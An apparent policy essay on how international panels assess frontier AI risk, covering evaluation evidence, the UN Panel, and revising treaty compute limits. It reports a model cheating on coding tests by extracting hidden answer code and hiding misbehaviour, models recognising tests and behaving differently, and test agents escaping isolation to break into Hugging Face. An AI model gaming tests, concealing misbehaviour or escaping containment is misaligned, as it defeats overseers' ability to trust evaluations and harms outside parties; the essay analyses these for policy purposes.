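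They also complain that the Panel criticises developers for assessing themselves and then relies on developers' evidence. The Panel's account of Anthropic's Mythos model, which found old security flaws in widely used software, supports this complaint. It cites the company's announcement and an article by Mozilla, which had used the model on its browser. Better sources may not have existed, but the Panel should have explained how much weight it gave these.

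Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that frontier AI and catastrophic risk crowd out everyday harms. Only one of the seven chapters on particular fields is mainly about security, and it also covers the environment. Others deal with jobs, human rights, neglected languages and child safety.

Haste also shows in small inconsistencies. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. The chapter on the economy gives a figure of roughly 60%, uses 1940 as the baseline, and applies the figure only to the United States. Delegates reviewing the text line by line would probably have noticed these differences.

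### From annual reports to a brief on one incident

The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. By then the evidence in the first report will be old. The Panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, that length would grow to between 2.7 and 5.7 times its starting value in the ten months between the reports.

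The Panel publishes thematic briefs to respond faster. It published the first on 21 September 2026, about two months after the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI had been testing the agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, explains that the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

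That distinction is useful to a treaty body, which could require different evidence standards for observed and projected harms. The Panel is less careful in its press release, where it concludes that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". This is a broad claim to rest largely on one incident, although the brief also draws on wider research.

At an event the same day, several Panel members warned against apocalyptic language about AI (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, and said experts still disagreed about the extrapolations. This disagreement would be more useful if the Panel's reports described it and gave the reasons for each view.

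### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. An interim version appeared six months later, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team also issued two short updates, in October and November 2025, because a yearly report had proved too slow.

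More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 report. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content, so no government could remove a sentence. The report covers only general-purpose AI, and mostly its risks, so its scope is much narrower than the UN Panel's. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio identified the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key change since the first edition at a summit session in February 2026.

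| | IPCC | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Several hundred scientists, selected by the IPCC's bureau | 40 experts, appointed by the General Assembly | More than 100 experts under one chair |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve the summary line by line | None | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Disagreement | Chapters present differing scientific views, and governments can have objections recorded | "Broad consensus", with no published procedure | Writers describe disputes among researchers, and advisers have no veto |
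| Uncertainty | Defined scales | Ordinary wording | Ordinary wording |
| Pace | Five to eight years for a full assessment | Yearly, plus briefs | About yearly, plus short updates |

The Safety Report is faster to produce because governments have less control over it. They also have less of a stake in the result, and the United States backed the first edition but not the second.

### One panel or two, votes or consensus

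Experts were arguing about the best design well before the UN Panel existed. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues favoured two tracks in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The UN would lead a broad assessment open to every country, while a smaller independent group would report faster on the risks of advanced AI. A universal panel has more legitimacy, but it has to cover what matters to all its members, from farming to languages, and its findings on dangerous capabilities may come late. With two reports, however, a government that dislikes one can quote the other, and countries outside the smaller group may not trust its work.

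Something close to the two-track arrangement now exists, but the tracks are less separate than the idea suggests. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and the UN Panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. If both tracks reach the same conclusion, governments should not count that as two independent confirmations.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed another way around the IPCC's slowness. An Advisory Council would seek consensus on the annual report but could approve it by a two-thirds majority. To build political support, the Council could also amend the wording, with a two-thirds vote on each change, and members who disagreed could say so in footnotes. The initiative's summary, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, also proposes reports every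 six months from working groups, which could publish preliminary drafts before the wider body had finished with them.

Suppose the experts write that current tests cannot rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. If a council of 30 required consensus, one member could hold up the sentence. Under the two-thirds rule, 11 members could block any amendment to it, but 20 could replace "cannot rule out" with "give no strong indication", which means something quite different. The IPCC requires authors to confirm any change against the evidence, and that rule would matter even more if a two-thirds majority could rewrite the text.

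The General Assembly created no such council, so the UN Panel's experts decide the final text of their own report. This protects the science from governments, but it also means that governments have not committed to the report. That loss may be small, since governments can approve a text and still refuse to welcome it, as happened at Katowice.

The remaining disagreement is about how close scientists should be to the people who write the rules. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) treats expert consensus as a basis for cooperation, and the UN stresses that its Panel will neither set nor enforce rules. Separating assessment from regulation protects scientists from some of the pressure of deciding which products companies may sell, and makes it easier to recruit experts from countries that disagree about policy.

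Scientists who work separately from rule-making may not answer the question that a rule depends on. A treaty body that learns AI agents are becoming more capable still doesn't know whether a limit of 10^24 operations is too high. The IPCC's 1.5°C report is a decent compromise, because negotiators chose the question and left the answer to the scientists.

Some supporters expect too much from consensus. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole, yet the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls global technical consensus a "necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment on AI harms. If consensus were a prerequisite, any country that could keep its experts from agreeing could prevent a treaty.

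### No access and no trigger

Neither AI group can make a developer open a model for inspection. The Panel's task under the UN resolution is to synthesise existing research, and the Safety Report's writers have no legal powers. The Panel observes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some of the more promising methods for detecting dishonesty require access to a model's internal workings, which the developer of a closed model can refuse to outsiders. IPCC authors have no power of inspection either, but they need it less, because scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission.

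Neither group can initiate a rule change. If the Panel suspected that a new model was hiding dangerous abilities during tests, it could publish a brief, ask the developer for data and report any refusal. It could not order a test, call an emergency meeting of governments or lower any compute threshold. By contrast, the EU's expert panel can send its alerts to a regulator, though no one has to act on them, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol must consider their panels' findings at least every four years.

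Several recent proposals would go further. In September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, that called on states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The power to convene states is the closest of these ideas to a trigger for revising the rules, although someone would still have to define the thresholds and decide when a model had crossed one.

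In October around 400 scientists, including Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

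The General Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms of reference during the session that begins in September 2027. It could then give the Panel a right to request data from developers, or require governments to respond to its findings. The resolution provides only that the Assembly "may" decide whether the current terms continue, and the United States has already voted against the Panel in its present form.

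## What evidence about frontier AI can and cannot show

Even if developers had to open their models to inspectors, a treaty body would still have to decide what the findings meant, and experts on frontier AI often disagree about that. In June 2026, for instance, one testing organisation made three estimates of the length of task that one model could complete, and the largest was more than twenty times the smallest.

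An assessor has to judge from test results what a model can do in the real world, whether that ability will lead to actual harm, and whether findings about today's models will apply to the next ones. Good evidence is scarce for each of these judgments, for different reasons.

### Deep uncertainty

A casino knows the odds at roulette, even though it doesn't know where the ball will land. A company with a new drug doesn't know how often the drug damages the liver, but it can agree with regulators on how to find out, and a larger trial will narrow the range. Under deep uncertainty, experts don't agree on a model or on the odds, and more data may not settle their disagreement, because each side can fit the data into its own account of how harm arises.

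Some researchers publish a probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call it "not meaningful" to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They point out that there are no past cases to calibrate a prediction against. If one expert says 1% and another says 20%, a committee can ask each of them what would change the number, but it can't ask that of an expert who rejects estimating the risk at all.

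### One model, three time horizons

The three estimates from June 2026 are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and come from METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimated how long a task, in human working time, the model would have a 50% chance of completing. METR calls this the 50% time horizon.

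GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
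|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None |

Suppose a model gets ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator discards the five cheating attempts, which leaves only half the data. METR had a worse version of this problem, because discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

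More runs would narrow the intervals but would not show which scoring rule is right. A government that wants to know whether the model could replace a programmer should probably count cheating as failure. But a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work properly, and finding a hidden answer is itself a hacking skill. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

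METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. A confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI the right to review the published account. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

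### Ten attempts at a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can take over a simulated company network in a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

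Six looks like a big improvement on three, but ten attempts are few. The standard exact method gives these 95% confidence intervals for a model's underlying success rate:

| Successes in ten attempts | Confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. The later version also finished a second simulated network that the earlier one had failed to finish, which gives AISI another reason to think the later version is stronger.

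The exact success rate hardly matters for some decisions. One success proves that the attack is possible under the conditions of the test, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 31%. A treaty body should therefore not take ten failures as proof of safety.

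AISI's tests could not establish whether Mythos Preview could break into a bank, even if they were repeated a thousand times. The test networks have no active defenders, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it is inside, and says it is not certain how the model would do against well-defended ones. The tests may also understate the model's abilities, because its results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computation.

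AISI's caution follows the approach that *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends to policymakers, which is to ask what someone claims, what the test measured, and whether the two match. One of the paper's examples is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but poor evidence that it reasons like a graduate scientist, which some developers have claimed.

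### Novices in a laboratory

Models also do well on written biology tests, which has led to fears that they could teach a beginner to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

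Participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%).

The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people in either group finished.

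AI seemed to help modestly. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the other group. The share of participants who reached a given stage was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

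The trial does not show what better models or more skilled users could do. Its newest model was already six months old when the results appeared in February 2026. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Unlike a real attacker, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

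### Tests that a model may recognise

Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use. This can make a reassuring result almost worthless, though it does little to weaken a worrying one. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran.

Suppose one in five models has a dangerous tendency, and a test reveals it in 90% of the models that have it. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 45% of them, and a model that passes has a 12% chance of being dangerous. If all of them do, a model that passes still has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to reality.

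METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to hide misbehaviour. These faults were easy to see, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

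This reasoning is sensible, but it would be awkward to write into an evidence standard. A fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that the developer has fixed the problem or that the model has become better at hiding it. Experts could draw opposite conclusions from the same fall, depending on whether they expect models to conceal their aims. This is a practical example of deep uncertainty. METR thinks that ordinary pre-release tests can't distinguish the two explanations, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so. Scholefield and colleagues note that the British institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

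### From capability to harm

A dangerous ability causes harm only if a person or an AI agent uses it and the defences fail. Sceptics have made this point about hacking, as reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster but weak evidence about the following years, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and victims may not notice a break-in for months.

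The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 provides evidence of actual harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several models got around the controls meant to isolate them and reached the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards.

CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company discovered it was responsible only when it asked for its Hugging Face credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. OpenAI published its full technical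 report on 26 August, more than three months after the behaviour emerged.

The incident shows that AI agents can escape from a test environment and break into another company's systems. It doesn't establish how often this would happen, because outsiders don't know how many similar tests ended without trouble. Because safeguards were reduced, the incident is also only indirect evidence about the products OpenAI sells.

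The outside investigation leaves gaps too. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, published 91 pages on the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the weeks when the behaviour developed. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

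One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. If it surprised a specialist, it would probably have surprised a treaty body too. But one company had some of the evidence before the harm occurred, and its staff did not act on it in time. Giving outsiders access to that evidence might have helped, even without any advance in the science of testing.

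### From today's models to the next

A treaty limit has to work for models that don't exist yet, so assessors must extrapolate. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the length by 8 and the second by about 34. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark a faster trend or an isolated jump.

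The test also can't answer that question because it has become too easy. Only six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can't tell how the model would do on a task that takes a week. A treaty body also can't assume that assessments will stay valid until the next product launch. Mythos Preview's later results, for example, came from a newer version of the same model.

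Expert forecasts don't easily solve the problem. Before the results of the biology trial were known, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They greatly overestimated how many people in the AI group would succeed, and had underestimated how hard the work was. The trial couldn't settle whether they were also wrong about how much AI helps, because its wide interval doesn't rule out the 2.25-fold increase in the success rate that their forecasts imply.

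The forecast of when AI will take over AI research may matter more than any other, because each generation of models could then speed up the next. Much of the evidence on this comes from developers. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied partly on OpenAI's scores because its own measurement had failed. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview using task-based tests, an internal survey, the trend in general capabilities and some external testing. Using several kinds of evidence is better than relying on a single measure, though a company's own staff have an interest in how the results look.

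Even an accurate figure for the share of research work that AI does can mislead people about how much faster research is moving. Suppose AI takes over 80% of a laboratory's work and does it twice as fast as people did. The other 20% takes as long as before, so a project that took 100 days now takes 60, and research speeds up by two thirds. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days. A treaty body told only that AI does 80% of the work would not know whether research was moving slightly faster or five times as fast.

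### The argument over evidence-based policy

The UN Panel's "evidence dilemma" comes from these gaps. Evidence may arrive too late, but governments that act without it may adopt useless or unnecessary rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced this choice in 2024, when he vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models and said that any approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

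That year Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and sixteen co-authors argued that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They and three others published a fuller case in 2025, which rests on roughly these premises:

1. Policy should rest on credible evidence. What counts as credible varies by field, since health policy relies mainly on trials and observed data, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts.
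2. The risk that matters is marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines.
3. There is good evidence for some harms, including scams and fake intimate images. There is only partial evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and experts make very different predictions about them.
4. Companies hold much of the missing information, and policy can bring it out.
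5. Governments should therefore encourage tests before release, require companies to disclose more, monitor effects after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

Bommasani and his co-authors also suggest deciding in advance which evidence would lead to which response. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could then agree on what to do if it does.

Casper and colleagues responded to the 2024 version. They accept that policy needs evidence, but they think the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure more than subtle ones, and many receive money from the industry.

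Unprecedented harms are especially hard to assess because there is no record of them until they happen. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 34%, by the same calculation as for AISI's ten attempts, so that record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

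They conclude from this that a high bar for evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They add that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation, most famously over tobacco. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with tobacco shows that people can make such demands in bad faith, but it doesn't show that Bommasani and his co-authors did. Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen had company ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. The 2025 version lists such ties and names tobacco and fossil fuels among the industries that exploited scientific uncertainty.

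Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information and usually cost much less.

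They list fifteen process measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted fourteen of these at least in part, while Britain had adopted only one, an AI institute. They also defend compute thresholds for this purpose, because setting a threshold too low mostly means extra paperwork for some companies if it only triggers registration.

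The two sides agree on most of what governments should do first. Both want tests before release, more disclosure and independent scrutiny, and neither thinks governments should wait for the evidence to appear by itself. They differ mainly on how much evidence should come before a burdensome restriction, and they disagree less on this than the titles of their articles suggest.

The argument for including process rules in a treaty is strong. A duty to report large training runs and serious incidents would be justified even if most fears about AI proved wrong, and a duty to report early warning signs might have exposed the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack sooner. A ban on training above a certain size is a substantive rule, and Casper and colleagues' argument does not establish that the present evidence is enough to justify one. Supporters of a ban need a further premise, such as that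 the harm could be irreversible and that waiting would be worse than an unnecessary halt. Better reporting would still leave deep uncertainty. METR, for example, could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon despite having unusually good access to the model.

### Designing tests backwards

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Luca Righetti (2024) starts from the decision that a test is supposed to inform. Righetti observes that most tests of dangerous abilities can reassure people that a model is safe but can't establish that it is dangerous. A model that fails a biology quiz is probably no help to a terrorist. If it passes, sceptics can reply that answering quiz questions is different from doing laboratory work. Evaluators then write a harder test, which the next model may pass too. Righetti fears that models could pass every available test while decision-makers still find the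 evidence too weak to justify a pause.

He suggests first imagining a test that would convince almost anyone, then working backwards to a practical one. His example is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each participant would get $50,000, access to a secure laboratory and perhaps three months, and half would have an AI mentor. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a similar idea, "limit evals", the hardest tests that could in principle inform a key decision. Evaluators could then design cheaper tests that a model would almost certainly pass if it could pass the hard one.

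Righetti is a senior author of the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, which is similar to his ideal test but simpler. Its result shows how hard the ideal test would be to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as the trial had. Developers would probably have replaced the models by the time such a large trial ended.

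Governments would also have to agree on what result counts as alarming. Righetti asks whether the threshold should be 5% of participants succeeding or 50%. A reader of his article raised the possibility that both groups do well. That would be frightening, but it would suggest that the danger didn't come from AI, so restricting models would do little about it. Settling these questions before the trial would at least stop governments from choosing the threshold that suits them once they know the result.

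Biology is one of the easier fields for this approach because researchers can substitute a harmless virus for a dangerous one. Nobody has an equally convincing substitute for loss of control. Evaluators can give an agent opportunities to escape from an isolated environment, but the test is safe only if the isolation works, and it failed at OpenAI in July 2026.

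## Revising a compute limit when the estimates disagree

Better tests would help a treaty body judge particular models, but a treaty that limits training computation also needs someone to keep revising the limit, because developers learn to get more out of each operation. Researchers disagree about how fast this happens. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly, but concedes that this doesn't settle how an expert panel would choose the new ones.

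### One limit, four answers

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^25 FLOP. That is within the range of real proposals, since *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four with strict limits between 10^24 and 10^27. If training becomes g times more efficient each year, then after t years a developer needs only 1/g^t as much computation for the same result. The limit that holds capability constant is therefore 10^25 / g^t. After two years it would be:

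| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Limit after two years | Share of the original limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 10^25 | All of it |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1/9 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1/36 |
| 50 | 4 × 10^21 | 1/2,500 |

The last of these limits would ban training that sixteen H100 chips could finish in about three days. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run of that size is too small to need approval.

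### Where the estimates come from

The estimate of about 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analyses how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text. A model's prediction error is roughly A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The paper represents better methods as yearly increases in the effective values of N and D. In the best fit, the computation needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means that the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

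Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reach about 6 by another method:

1. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks.
2. They assume that capability equals k × log(F) + b. F is the training computation, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data.
3. They estimate k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in one family share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average is 0.168.
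4. Among the most capable models of their time, b rises by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about 6.

k is the weak point because it is based on only twelve models. LLaMA 2 alone would give a yearly gain of 4, and LLaMA 3.1 alone would give 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement. For each of twelve score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he drew a line through the models that set new records for reaching that level with the least computation. The slopes range from a yearly gain of about 2× to about 30,000×. Their median is 16×, and their average, using Scher's own weights, is close to 60×. His overall estimate is 20×, with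 an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

A commenter on the full post argued that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable, and attributed it to two models that had used unusually large amounts of computation. Scher removed them, which lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16. The commenter agreed that those models were not the main cause and that 3 was too low for what Scher was measuring.

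### Why the estimates can all be roughly right

The three estimates measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The 2025 study uses benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and excludes distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's output. Scher measures how little compute a later developer needs to match what someone else has already done. Matching a result is easier than achieving it first, because the later developer knows that it is possible and may be able to train on the first developer's output.

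Estimates can differ widely even when they come from a single dataset. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Improvements shared across all developers reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. But among major developers' models that reached a modest score, the smallest needed 50 times less computation than the first. With smaller developers included, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold.

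A treaty limit has to constrain the most efficient developer, so the average gain across the field is probably too low to use. Scher's catch-up rate seems closer to the right measure for capabilities that larger models already have, but it may be too high for capabilities that no model has reached, because developers have no better model to copy.

The formula also assumes that g is the same at every scale, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the gains grew with computation. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A naive extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below that amount of computation.

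If efficiency gains shrink at smaller scales, the formula lowers the limit too far. Suppose training becomes 6 times more efficient in the first year, but only 3 times in the second because the limit is now lower. The right limit after two years is 5.6 × 10^23, twice what the formula gives for g = 6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless developers have more computation. But it suggests that researchers who cannot scale up might get better at small training runs, as academics have to.

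Anson Ho, a lead author on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, now puts the yearly gain at around 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his answer might change from day to day. He thinks the biggest problem is a shortage of good data, since developers often don't publish how much computation they used. A treaty that required them to report it would improve the estimates needed to revise the treaty's compute limit.

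### What the formula leaves out

Post-training can make a model much more capable with little extra computation. Epoch AI lists gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training computation for individual techniques, and roughly 10 times for early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If a new technique with a tenfold gain appeared during the two years, the limit for g = 3 would have to fall from 1.1 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^23. But the treaty body would have to avoid counting the same gain twice, because estimates based on benchmarks already include some gains from post-training.

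The formula also does not count the computation a finished model uses when it runs. A developer can improve a model's results by letting it work on a problem for longer, and this adds nothing to its training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold attaches any obligation to this added computation. Barnett notes that if dangerous results required a lot of it, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors might already be watching those. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, is harder to detect because it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

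The formula also leaves out falling chip prices, since an operation counts the same whatever it costs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a training run of a given size costs less than half as much after two years. If efficiency also improved sixfold each year, a given capability would cost about 80 times less. So even if a limit held capability constant, more people could afford to train a model of that capability, or to break the rules.

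### Weighing probabilities

Even a perfect estimate of g would only show how much more capable models could become if the limit stayed the same. The treaty body would still have to decide whether the benefits of preventing that outweighed the drawbacks.

The usual approach is to compare expected losses. Let p be the probability of a harm that a tighter limit would avert, L the size of that harm, and C the loss that tightening would cause. The treaty body should tighten the limit if p × L is greater than C. If C is 1 and L is 200, both invented values, the break-even probability is 1/200, or 0.5%.

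Suppose experts' estimates of p range from 0.1% to 10%. At 0.1%, tightening the limit prevents an expected loss of 0.2 but causes a loss of 1, so the limit should stay where it is. At 10%, tightening prevents an expected loss of 20, so the limit should fall. The rule therefore gives opposite answers within the range of expert opinion.

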